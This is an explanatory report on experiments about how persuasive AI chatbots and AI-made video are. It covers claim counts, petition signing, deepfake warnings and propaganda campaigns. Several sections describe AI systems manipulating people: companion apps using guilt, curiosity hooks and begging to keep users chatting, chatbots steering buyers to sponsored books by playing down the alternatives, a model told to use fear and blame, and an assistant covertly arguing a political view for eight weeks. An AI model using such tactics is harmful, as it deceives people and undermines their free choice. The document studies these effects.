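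### Slowing the AI down

The AI's most obvious advantage was speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. The researchers therefore tested a version of the AI limited to about a debater's speed and length, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This version was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI and made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37.

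These figures give a rough idea of how persuasion might depend on the number of claims. Going from 37 claims to 12 means halving the number a little over one and a half times, since 37 halves to 18.5 and then to about 9:

*number of halvings = log₂(37 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.6*

*loss per halving = 4.2 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 2.6 points*

On this scale, cutting 40 claims to 20 reduces persuasion as much as cutting 20 to 10, so each extra claim adds less than the one before. This pattern fits the observed drop better than a fixed gain per claim. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.3 points per claim for older models. At that rate, losing 25 claims should have lowered persuasion by about 7.5 points, nearly twice the actual drop.

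The 2.6 points cannot be treated as the causal effect of halving the claims, because the length and speed of the replies also changed. A long reply may look more authoritative whatever it contains, and it leaves the reader less time to think of objections. Waiting a minute and a half for two or three sentences is also tedious, and participants enjoyed talking to the slowed-down AI less.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the claims themselves mattered. Slowing the AI down lowered ratings of its arguments and of how much people learned by about 12 points each, but lowered ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood by only 6 or 7. When they analyzed the number of claims and the number of words in conversations together, the number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion.

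The slowed-down AI made claims more densely, with one in about every 30 words, compared with one in about every 50 for the unrestricted version. These figures estimate the length of a conversation by multiplying words per reply by replies per conversation. If the claims did matter, their total number mattered rather than their density. A cleaner experiment would keep the length and speed of replies the same and randomly vary how many claims they contain.

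Chatbots are also making more claims as models change. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a newer chatbot given the same persuasion instructions made 2.0 claims per message, compared with 0.7 in the 2025 experiments.

### Whether people noticed the false claims

The most important result on accuracy comes from comparing 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI models. The average number of claims in a group predicted its persuasive effect with an R² of 0.89, meaning it accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect between groups. The number of *accurate* claims predicted the effect less well, with an R² of 0.75. If only accurate claims had persuaded people, including the inaccurate ones should have made the prediction worse.

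On its own, this comparison is suggestive at best, because it rests on only thirteen averages and groups with more claims also tend to have more true ones. Automated fact-checkers also make mistakes, which would weaken the link between accurate claims and persuasion even if falsehoods had no effect.

The participants' own judgements support this finding. After each conversation, they rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings had a correlation of 0.05 with the share of claims that were actually false, so that share explained only about 0.25% of the variation in the ratings. Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

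Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect outside politics in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They asked people to predict, for example, whether a student would pass a course, and showed them an AI's prediction. People followed the AI more often when it also explained its reasoning, whether the prediction was right or wrong.

If accuracy hardly mattered in these experiments, it was because people did not notice the falsehoods. Participants received about 37 claims in roughly 15 minutes and had little time to check any of them. In this respect they were more like a German watching *Jud Süß* than a soldier on leave watching the newsreel.

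People seem to resist persuasion when they have a reason for doubt. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT argued for the consensus view among academic economists. ChatGPT persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased. Goebbels similarly believed that propaganda lost its effect once audiences recognised it as propaganda.

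### Reasons or an impression of expertise

The number of claims might also persuade people without giving them any reasons. Someone who knows little about rail fares may assume that an AI that gives 37 facts must understand the subject, and agree without considering any of them. The AI's statistics would then work rather like the percentages in *Der ewige Jude*.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Or people might take its length as a sign that the case is strong. All three would produce the same relationship between the number of claims and persuasion.

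Research on conspiracy theories gives some support to the view that the content matters. In these experiments, a model argues people out of a false belief, such as that the American government is hiding evidence of aliens. *Just the facts* reports a test of eight versions of such conversations with 1,297 people. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, summarises the research as showing that the facts in the model's replies account for most of the persuasive effect. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the conversations worked just as well when researchers described the AI as an expert, implying that it was human.

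So people were not simply deferring to a computer, though they may still have been deferring to anyone who knew so many facts. A better test would give some people many weak arguments and others a few strong ones. If the number of claims persuades people mainly as a sign of expertise, the many weak arguments should persuade nearly as well as the few strong ones.

The conspiracy research also shows that a model can use the same abundance of information to correct a false belief. The method does not favour falsehood, though it also seems to offer people no protection from it.

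### When emotional wording helps

Models instructed to be emotional still give reasons. *Mind What You Ask For* (2025) compared the language that several models produced under emotional and rational instructions, and found more of the usual signs of reasoned argument under the emotional ones. Comparing two such sets of instructions therefore doesn't cleanly compare feeling with reason.

A better method is to keep the argument and change only its tone. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o rewrote arguments to make them more or less emotional without changing their meaning. In most cases, readers found both versions about equally convincing. When tone mattered, emotion helped more often than it hurt, especially in political debates.

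Other studies have found that emotional messages were no more persuasive, or were less so. Marusich and colleagues cite two in which emotional messages from models persuaded people less than logical ones. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found no significant effect of emotional content and suggested that models benefited from sounding more certain than people did. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also examined certainty, but it did not explain the AI's advantage in their experiments.

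The strongest evidence against a general advantage for information comes from Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They used the same information instructions as the 2025 experiments, but with newer models and two American issues, immigration and the minimum wage. Their figures show the rise in the percentage of people who took the chatbot's side:

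| Model | Instructions to use information | Instructions only to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.3 | 17.4 |
| Grok 4 | 13.7 | 10.4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13.6 | 15.9 |
| GPT-5 | 11.0 | 20.4 |

The gains for Claude and Grok are small compared with the margins of error. The loss for GPT-5 is harder to dismiss, because an older OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, also did worse with the information instructions in an earlier experiment. Without those instructions, the models appealed more to morals and values.

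Chen and colleagues then had another model rate how strongly each conversation featured various strategies. Named sources and numbers had no measurable association with attitude change. Urging people to act, for example by signing a petition, had the strongest association, and GPT-5 did this unusually often when it was free to choose its approach. But this may be a result of persuasion rather than a cause, since a chatbot may suggest a petition because the other person has started to agree.

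These results don't directly contradict the findings on claim density, because rating how prominent evidence is in a conversation is different from counting the claims in it. A model may make many claims without naming sources. But the results show that telling a model to use information does not reliably make it more persuasive. Emotion and values may also matter more for some models or issues than the 2025 averages suggest.

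### Paid attention and typed arguments

Participants in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' experiments earned about £12 an hour, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few people would give a political argument that much attention without being paid. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion only about a tenth as far as one openly persuasive conversation. Lin and colleagues' participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

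The experiments also took place entirely in writing, which puts human persuaders at a disadvantage. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, a debater could say nearly 240 words in the 95 seconds it took to type 54. If the AI wins because it can fit more claims into a conversation, its lead might shrink a great deal face to face. Canvassers who type also can't use their voice and facial expressions, which may be what they depend on most.

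Text also leaves out most of what made film seem powerful, including close-ups, music and a crowded cinema in which people could hear each other laugh or gasp. Chen and colleagues compared conversations with chatbots to a video of less than a minute, in which a person argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and the conversations raised it by 20.3. But the conversations gave people much more material, and a campaign clip is a poor substitute for a feature film. Still, Wittenberg and colleagues found that video had only a small advantage over transcripts, which makes it less likely that pictures alone would reverse the result.

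### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recontacted their participants, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same issues again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations.

| | Effect immediately afterwards | Effect 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, not significant |

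The AI's effect had shrunk to about a seventh of its original size but was still detectable. This makes it unlikely that participants had only been trying to please the researchers, since few would remember months later which answer had seemed welcome. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, so much of the fading probably happens early.

The follow-up is also relevant to whether people evaluated the claims or were just swayed by their number. Psychologists generally expect opinions formed with little thought to fade faster. The AI's effect did not fade faster than the human one, which is slight evidence against the idea that its long replies merely overwhelmed people. The remaining human effect is too uncertain to support a stronger conclusion.

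The effect of *The Birth of a Nation* on Peterson and Thurstone's schoolchildren seemed to fade much less, though this is uncertain because the study had no control group. The children may have had few later experiences to correct the impression the film left, whereas British adults who discuss a national policy will keep hearing about it from other people.

### Raising money

In a fourth experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues let each participant donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, participants chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with an AI about something unrelated. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity.

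The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave, gave more. It had instructions to explain what a donation would concretely achieve. This is a kind of information, but facts about helping children can also arouse sympathy.

Participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven methods the researchers asked about, including emotional appeal. People who have just decided to give may think well of everything their partner said, so these ratings can't show which method worked. The experiment also had no version of the AI that relied on emotion alone.

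About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and the same choice. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave. The facts that change people's opinions may also not move them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which tested behaviour such as signing petitions, instructing models to use information made them better at changing people's attitudes but not their actions.

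## How conversational AI moves people to act

American recruits who watched *The Battle of Britain* learned its facts but did not become keener to fight. An attitude is what someone thinks of a cause, and a behaviour is what they do about it, such as signing a petition, giving money or enlisting. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only attitudes, but *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* measured both.

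### Counting real signatures

The researchers ran two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, with 14,779 adults in the UK, some of whom took part in both. Each person first rated their support for one of eight real petitions, such as Liberty's against facial recognition or the Woodland Trust's on protecting trees. They then chatted for about seven minutes with a model such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers had instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing this aim. A control group chatted with a model about something neutral, such as recycling.

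Afterwards the researchers asked everyone whether they wanted to sign. People who said yes could go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation, and click a button to sign. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. This is a much better measure than asking people whether they would sign, although signing still means only spending a minute and getting some unwanted email.

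The persuasive conversations raised the petition signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The second used different models, instructions and some different petitions, so the larger effect doesn't show that AI became more persuasive in six months. The control group got the same invitation to sign, so being asked can't explain the effect. But no group read a leaflet or talked to a human campaigner, so the experiments don't show how much of the effect depended on AI.

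People also gave the organisations about 8 pence more from their participation bonus. When the researchers let them raise more money by doing a dull task, clicking a screen up to 100 times, the conversations added only 2.3 clicks. That effect was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

### Changing opinions and getting signatures

The first experiment tested 15 versions of the persuasive chatbot, combining five models with three kinds of instructions. The versions that raised support for a petition most were not generally the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05, and it was 0.18 in the second experiment, which compared eight strategies.

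How much people said they had learned predicted one effect but not the other:

| Correlation with how much people said they learned | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on support for the petition | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Effect on signing | −0.15 | −0.16 |

These correlations rest on very few versions. By the usual calculation, the true correlation between changing opinions and getting signatures could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment, and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. The eight strategies also had similar effects on signing, so there was little variation to predict. The researchers found no evidence of a link, but a moderate one could easily exist.

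The study also compared versions of a chatbot, not individual people. A person whose opinion of a petition improved may well have been more likely to sign it. The result only means that the version best at changing opinions won't necessarily collect the most signatures.

### Emotion against seven other strategies

Unlike the earlier experiments on political opinions, the second petition experiment included an "emotional activation" strategy. It instructed the model to arouse empathy and moral outrage by using vivid images, taking the point of view of those affected, and pointing to injustice. *Potemkin* and *Rainbow* attempted the same kind of emotional mobilisation through film rather than text.

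| Strategy | What the model tried to do | Increase in signing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Choose freely among the other seven | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Get the person to plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to a specific promise | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and outrage | 16.2–20.6 |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | 16.2–20.6 |
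| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine regretting not having acted | 16.2–20.6 |
| Impact information | Show what one person's action can achieve | 16.2–20.6 |
| Issue information | Give facts and expert findings about the issue | 16.2 |

The average for all eight strategies was 19.7 points, so the four in the middle must have averaged about 19. Issue information, the weakest strategy for signing, was among the best at changing opinions. Similarly, in the first experiment, instructions to give information about the issue raised support for the petition almost three times as much as randomly chosen instructions did, but they raised signing by 12 points, compared with 13 for the random instructions.

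Every strategy in the experiment worked, including emotional activation, and the whole range was only 7.5 points. With about 1,000 people per strategy, a gap of up to roughly 4 points between two of them could easily be chance, so emotional activation may have been no better than issue information. The experiment therefore doesn't show that facts change minds while feelings move people to act. The best single strategy was getting people to plan the practical details, which is very different from Eisenstein's emotional shocks.

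All eight strategies also included a basic instruction to get the person to sign. A persistent, polite request may account for much of their effect, whatever else the model said. The strategies overlapped too, because a fact about how farmers keep pigs can upset people as much as a vivid description.

### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

The researchers explain their results by distinguishing persuasion, which changes the minds of the unconvinced, from mobilisation, which gets people who already agree to act. Suppose a conversation moves an opponent of a petition from 2 to 4 on a seven-point scale of support. That is a large change, but 4 is neutral, so the person probably still won't sign. Another conversation might get a supporter to sign while leaving their support at 6.

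The data fit this account. The conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand and increased signing mostly among people who had. The researchers had not committed to this analysis in advance. Supporters had less room to move up the attitude scale, which could by itself explain why their attitudes changed less, but a check suggested that it did not.

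Other studies differ on whose opinions AI changes most. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI outperformed human persuaders by 8.7 points among people who began fairly unfavourable to a policy and by 3.7 points among those who began fairly favourable. They acknowledge that this may be partly because people who began favourable had less room to move up the scale. Bai and colleagues, who tested written messages instead of conversations, found larger effects on people who already somewhat supported the policy.

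The results on signing resemble the historical finding that propaganda worked best where it matched existing opinion. German radio propaganda, for example, worked best in places with a history of antisemitism.

The parallel does not hold for opinions. Nazi indoctrination also had more effect on attitudes where prejudice was already strong, whereas the petition conversations changed attitudes mostly among the unconvinced. One possible reason is that German children heard the same message for years, during which their families may have reinforced or resisted it. A seven-minute chat gives family and neighbours no chance to do either. Researchers studying Nazi Germany also had to infer people's earlier opinions, while the AI researchers could ask each person.

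The actions were very different too. Someone who denounces a neighbour or joins the Klan needs to know that the authorities will allow it and that others will approve, but someone signing a legal petition alone at a computer doesn't. If propaganda mobilises people mainly by showing them that others agree, as it may have done in Germany and Rwanda, these experiments didn't test the main way it works.

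### Fear, guilt and blame

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested appeals harsher than sympathy for children or animals, in research with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Gemini 3 Pro tried to steer people towards one side of a public policy question, an investment choice or a choice between two food supplements. One version was told to use manipulative techniques, such as appealing to fear and guilt or maligning an out-group. Another had the same hidden goal but no such instructions, and was told not to deceive. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

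In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of the manipulative version's replies contained at least one of these techniques, compared with 8.8 percent for the other version. Both versions got more people than the cards did to agree to sign a petition that participants believed was genuine. The two versions did not differ significantly on this measure, even though the manipulative one used fear, blame and guilt more than three times as often. Neither version significantly increased donations to a political cause.

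This is some evidence against the idea that hatred and fear are especially good at moving people to act, but the test was weak. About 70 percent of the manipulative version's replies contained none of the techniques, and the other version sometimes used them without being told to. People were also always offered a petition that matched their final opinion, and a signature counted only if that opinion was the one the model had argued for, so the measure mixes persuading people with getting them to act.

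The manipulative version had an advantage on some measures of belief about investments and supplements. Akbulut and colleagues counted the techniques only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear whether fear and guilt produced that advantage. Both versions made people more willing than the cards did to stake bonus money on an investment, but neither significantly changed what people did about supplements.

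A smaller experiment with charity chatbots, *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), also found no clear advantage for emotion. Some versions of the chatbot used emotional reasoning, but the style of reasoning made no significant difference to how much people donated. The sample was only a few hundred people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

### Steering a choice by playing down the alternatives

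Commercial persuasion offers another test of emotional language. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American readers to choose an e-book from a large catalogue. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When a search page listed the sponsored books first, 22.4 percent of people chose one, about what chance would produce. When a chatbot showed them first but described them neutrally, the figure was only slightly higher, at 26.8 percent. When the chatbot was instructed to persuade, 61.2 percent chose a sponsored book.

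The persuasive chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book in emotional language. This praise did not predict which books people chose, but it was so common that the analysis was unlikely to detect any effect. The best predictors of people's choices were caveats about the other books and flat, perfunctory descriptions of them. Outright false claims were rare.

Salvi and colleagues did not assign these tactics at random, so the tactics may not have caused people's choices. Still, the pattern suggests that a chatbot can steer people while saying little that is false, by choosing what to mention about each option. The German film about Katyn similarly misled viewers by leaving out Nazi atrocities.

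Getting people to pick a book is also much easier than getting them to act politically. Most participants presumably had no strong views about the books on offer, and they gave up nothing by choosing one over another. But the persuasion was not completely shallow, because when the researchers offered $1 in place of the book, people in the persuasive conditions kept their choice about as often as everyone else. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5 percentage points fewer kept it.

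### Getting people to listen and stay

All these experiments paid their participants. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) separates persuasion into two steps: getting people to engage with a message, and getting them to accept it. Paid experiments mostly measure the second step. If only 1 in 100 people a campaign contacted agreed to chat, a 19.7-point effect would produce about 2 extra signatures for every 1,000 people contacted. The petition researchers suspect getting people to engage may matter more than choosing the right technique.

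Emotion may be more useful for this first step. According to Neuroscience News, Stefan Leach and colleagues at Lancaster University analysed over 1.2 million X posts that linked to nearly 25,000 petitions. Posts expressing moral outrage got more likes and reposts, but not necessarily more signatures for the petitions. In PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online but doesn't always inspire people to sign*, Leach says outrage can still raise awareness of an injustice. The researchers observed posts people chose to write, so they can't show how the same petitions would have done with calmer posts.

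Companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance, often use emotional appeals to keep people's attention. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye, using GPT-4o to play the user in 200 farewells on each app. In five of the apps, including Replika and Character.ai, an average of 37.4 percent of the replies were emotionally manipulative. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, so companion chatbots don't have to behave this way.

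The researchers then had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and people could leave or continue:

| The companion's reply | Messages people sent afterwards | Seconds they stayed |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| It wants to say one more thing | 3.60 | 98 |
| It grabs the person's arm (described in text) | 1.59 | 63 |
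| It complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| It asks if the person is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| It needs the person and begs them to stay | 0.93 | 42 |

When people said they wanted to leave, every manipulative reply from the AI companion kept them longer than the neutral one, but the most openly emotional plea had the smallest effect. The most effective reply made people curious by hinting at information they didn't have. People also sent more messages when a reply angered them, often to object. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why they stayed. In a sample of people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, so a longer conversation is poor evidence that the companion had persuaded them.

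When De Freitas and colleagues showed these replies to another group, the cruder appeals, begging and grabbing, made people much more inclined to quit the app, while the appeal to curiosity did not. All the participants in these experiments had only just met the companion or were imagining using one. Guilt might work better on someone who has talked to the same companion every day for months.

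## AI-made video and persuasion outside the laboratory

The chatbots in these experiments argued in writing, but AI can now produce pictures and sound too. Experiments with AI-made video are fewer and smaller than those with chatbots, but Iranian and Russian propagandists have already used it in war. One large study has also tested hidden persuasion by a chatbot that people used for everyday tasks.

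### Deepfakes compared with text and real footage

A deepfake is a video in which AI makes someone appear to say or do something they never did. If people believe what they see, a fake confession on video should do more damage than the same confession in print. The review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* notes that scholars have speculated a great deal about such harms, and cites evidence that people overestimate their ability to spot a fake.

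*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) tested homemade deepfakes by presenting invented political scandals to 443 people as deepfake video, synthetic audio or text. The deepfakes gave some people false memories of the scandals, and in some cases reduced their reported intention to vote for the politician by up to 20 percent. But they were not consistently more effective than plain text. Wittenberg and colleagues had similarly found that human-made clips changed opinions only slightly more than transcripts did. Gillian Murphy, who led an earlier study of deepfakes and false memories, also did not consider deepfakes a "uniquely powerful threat", according to Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories*. She acknowledged that they might spread further than other misinformation or stay in the memory longer.

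*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) compared deepfakes with real footage. The researchers filmed an actor as John Carter, a fictional local official who admits in a bar that he took a bribe, and made a deepfake by swapping in another man's face. Of the people who saw the deepfake without a warning, 86 percent judged Carter guilty because of the video, compared with 90 percent for the real recording. A later experiment used an entirely AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing that she had eaten meat. It convinced 88 percent of viewers, compared with 83 percent for the real recording.

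Tools from 2022 to 2024 could therefore already produce a fake about as convincing as a recording of an actor. Propagandists have always been able to hire actors, but AI lowers the price and lets them use the face of someone the audience trusts. Clark and Lewandowsky could not test the effect of a trusted face because they had made up both characters.

None of these experiments used a talking avatar that could reply. An avatar would give a chatbot a face and a voice but would slow it down. An avatar speaking 150 words a minute would take about two minutes to say the 294 words that Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbot delivered almost at once.

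### When viewers know that a video is fake

Clark and Lewandowsky mainly tested whether a warning would stop a deepfake from influencing people. Before the video, some participants read that deepfakes exist, and others read that this video was one. A control group saw a version in which a slot machine drowned out Carter's confession. The table gives the share of participants who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

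| Video | No warning | Warned that deepfakes exist | Warned that this video is a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, deepfake | 86% | 63% | 47% |
| Bribe, real recording | 90% | 82% | 66% |
| Eating meat, deepfake | 88% | – | 56% |
| Eating meat, real recording | 83% | – | 79% |

In the control group for the bribery video, 10 percent judged Carter guilty on this basis. That makes it possible to estimate how much of the deepfake's influence survived the specific warning:

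*share of influence remaining = (warned − control) ÷ (unwarned − control) = (47 − 10) ÷ (86 − 10) ≈ 49 percent*

The same calculation using average guilt ratings gives 37 percent. Both figures are rough because each group had only 34 to 48 people, but the warning seems to have removed at least half of the deepfake's influence.

Some participants may not have believed the warning, but in the first experiment, 54 percent of those who said they thought the video was fake still judged Carter guilty because of it, compared with 12 percent of the control group. The figures in the later experiments were 45 and 50 percent. This is the best evidence so far that audiences notice a falsehood and don't care, which is the stronger reading of the claim about propaganda.

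The experiments have a serious weakness, which Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge. Carter does not exist, and participants knew almost nothing about him except what the video showed. When asked if he was guilty, they may have answered about the story, just as a filmgoer might call Süß guilty without believing that *Jud Süß* records real events. Clark and Lewandowsky rightly point out that people readily judge characters in films they know to be fiction, but this seems to strengthen the objection.

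PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in which fact-checks failed to repair the damage deepfakes did to politicians' reputations, although the clips showed changes of position so extreme that they were easier to recognise as fakes. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, a deepfake showed a witness accusing someone else of a crime. Giving people further reasons to distrust the witness did not make the warning more effective.

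Labels on written arguments may have even less effect. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them*, reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which such labels did not change how persuasive the messages were, even though most participants believed the labels. This is much less worrying than the results on deepfakes, because an argument written by AI can still be sound, while a fake confession is not evidence of anything.

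Warnings also made some people doubt genuine evidence. When Clark and Lewandowsky wrongly labelled the real recording of Carter a deepfake, the share who found him guilty because of it fell from 90 to 66 percent. Somebody caught on camera could exploit this by calling genuine footage fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. EDMO's *The First AI War* gives an example from the conflict between Iran and Israel, in which people dismissed a genuine photograph of a corpse in Tehran as a picture from Syria. In 1944, the Soviet commission at Katyn similarly tried to discredit a true accusation.

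Outside an experiment, a warning that a video is fake usually comes after the video has spread, and a sleeper effect is most likely when the warning comes late. Clark and Lewandowsky warned people before the video and questioned them straight after it, so their results may understate how much of its influence returns later.

### A Russian propaganda site before and after AI

DC Weekly looked like an American news site but belonged to a Russian influence operation. At first it copied articles almost word for word from a few partisan outlets. In September 2023 its operators began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite other outlets' stories. They sometimes published the model's notes by mistake, including a note that the article favoured Republicans and put Democrats in a negative light. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) could compare the site before and after the switch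 to GPT-3 because it was so sudden.

With AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busiest earlier period, on a wider range of subjects. Wack and colleagues tested twenty of its articles about the war in Ukraine, half from before it used AI and half from after, on 880 Americans. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main point. The AI-assisted articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

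This is good evidence that AI helped the operators produce more propaganda of about the same quality, although they may have changed other things at the same time. It doesn't show that they persuaded more people. The survey participants had to read an article, whereas real readers had to find the site first, and Wack and colleagues did not measure what those readers came to think.

DC Weekly mostly published other outlets' news with a slant, probably to make the site look like a newspaper so that readers would believe the dozen or more invented stories its operators mixed in. Goebbels valued true reports for a similar reason. One of the invented stories claimed that President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine had bought several luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media.

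### Counting views of AI-made video

The best-known AI propaganda of 2026 was a series of Lego-style cartoons. Their producer, Explosive Media, calls itself independent, but RRM Canada's *Explosive Media*, a Canadian government analysis, links it to the Iranian state. In 2025 the group made videos in Farsi with human presenters, but few people watched them. On 7 March 2026, early in the war between the United States and Iran, it switched to English-language cartoons, many of them critical of President Trump, and its audience grew quickly. Only about 4 million of the at least 83 million views that month came from accounts in Iran and Russia. MyJoyOnline reports that fewer than ten people make the videos.

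The group changed its language and style during a war that had just become world news, so we can't tell how much of the growth came from AI.

Viewers could not mistake the cartoons' Lego figures for a factual record. RTÉ attributes the cartoons' appeal to humour and ridicule rather than argument, which makes them closer to agitation than to a pseudo-documentary such as *Der ewige Jude*. Hitler's objection to ridicule concerned soldiers, but most people watching these cartoons were far from the fighting. Propagandists may often use AI openly. Daepp et al. (2025) interviewed people who make or combat AI propaganda in Taiwan and India, and found that deception was neither the main reason for using AI nor the main source of its impact.

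Other campaigns do try to deceive. *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (Bern, 2026) describes how Russian sources use AI-made video to claim territory that Russia has not taken. *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, attributes such videos to Russian military units. People near the front can check these claims, much as they could check the false victories in the German newsreel. Pro-Kremlin channels have also spread deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers calling for surrender, according to the website gen-ai.news (2026).

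Some of the largest view totals mix AI-made video with other material. ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) counts views of false and misleading posts of every kind. IBTimes UK's *AI Pro-Trump Propaganda Is Generating Billions of Impressions* quotes a White House figure for the administration's own war videos, without showing that AI made all of them. IranWire describes three fake videos from an earlier round of the conflict, when many clips also used footage from video games or unrelated wars. By contrast, *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) examines a network of more than 50 fake X accounts that used AI to urge Iranians to revolt, and finds that few real users seemed to engage with it.

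| Material | Reported reach | Source |
|---|---|---|
| White House videos about the Iran war | Over 2 billion impressions in a few days | IBTimes UK |
| Posts from two pro-Iranian networks on X | Over 1 billion views in a month | ISD |
| Three fake videos from the earlier conflict | Over 100 million views | IranWire |
| Explosive Media's Lego-style cartoons | At least 83 million views in a month | RRM Canada |
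| Deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers | About 130,000 views in two weeks | gen-ai.news |
| Posts urging Iranians to revolt | Tens of thousands of views for some posts | Fittarelli and colleagues |

None of these sources compares the opinions of people who saw the material with those of similar people who didn't. A view is also weaker evidence of attention than a cinema ticket, because a view may last only a few seconds, while someone who bought a ticket to *Jud Süß* usually sat through the film. One person can also account for many views, yet RRM Canada describes its 83 million as "users" in one place and "views" in another.

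People may also watch or share a video for reasons unrelated to its message. According to Small Wars Journal, the news media covered the Lego-style cartoons partly as novelties. Makers of war videos may not care about persuasion either. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* notes that X pays users according to how often others see their posts, so users can earn money by faking footage of spectacular explosions.

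### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. A company that wanted to influence its users without their noticing would have to be subtler. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports an experiment in which Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested this kind of covert influence.

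Researchers built an AI assistant with web search and a voice mode, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks to get to know it. For the next eight weeks, the assistant secretly argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other users had the ordinary assistant. At the end, some users in this second group had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

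The eight weeks of hidden argument shifted support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point, though the true figure could be from −1.6 to 3.7, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the effects were 0.034 standard deviations for the hidden argument and 0.36 for the open conversation.

The assistant had trouble bringing basic income into conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40 percent still never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. When the subject came up, the sentences that named it totaled about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

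Being in the hidden-persuasion group raised the share of people who met the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing by this gives the effect on the people the argument actually reached:

*effect per person reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations*

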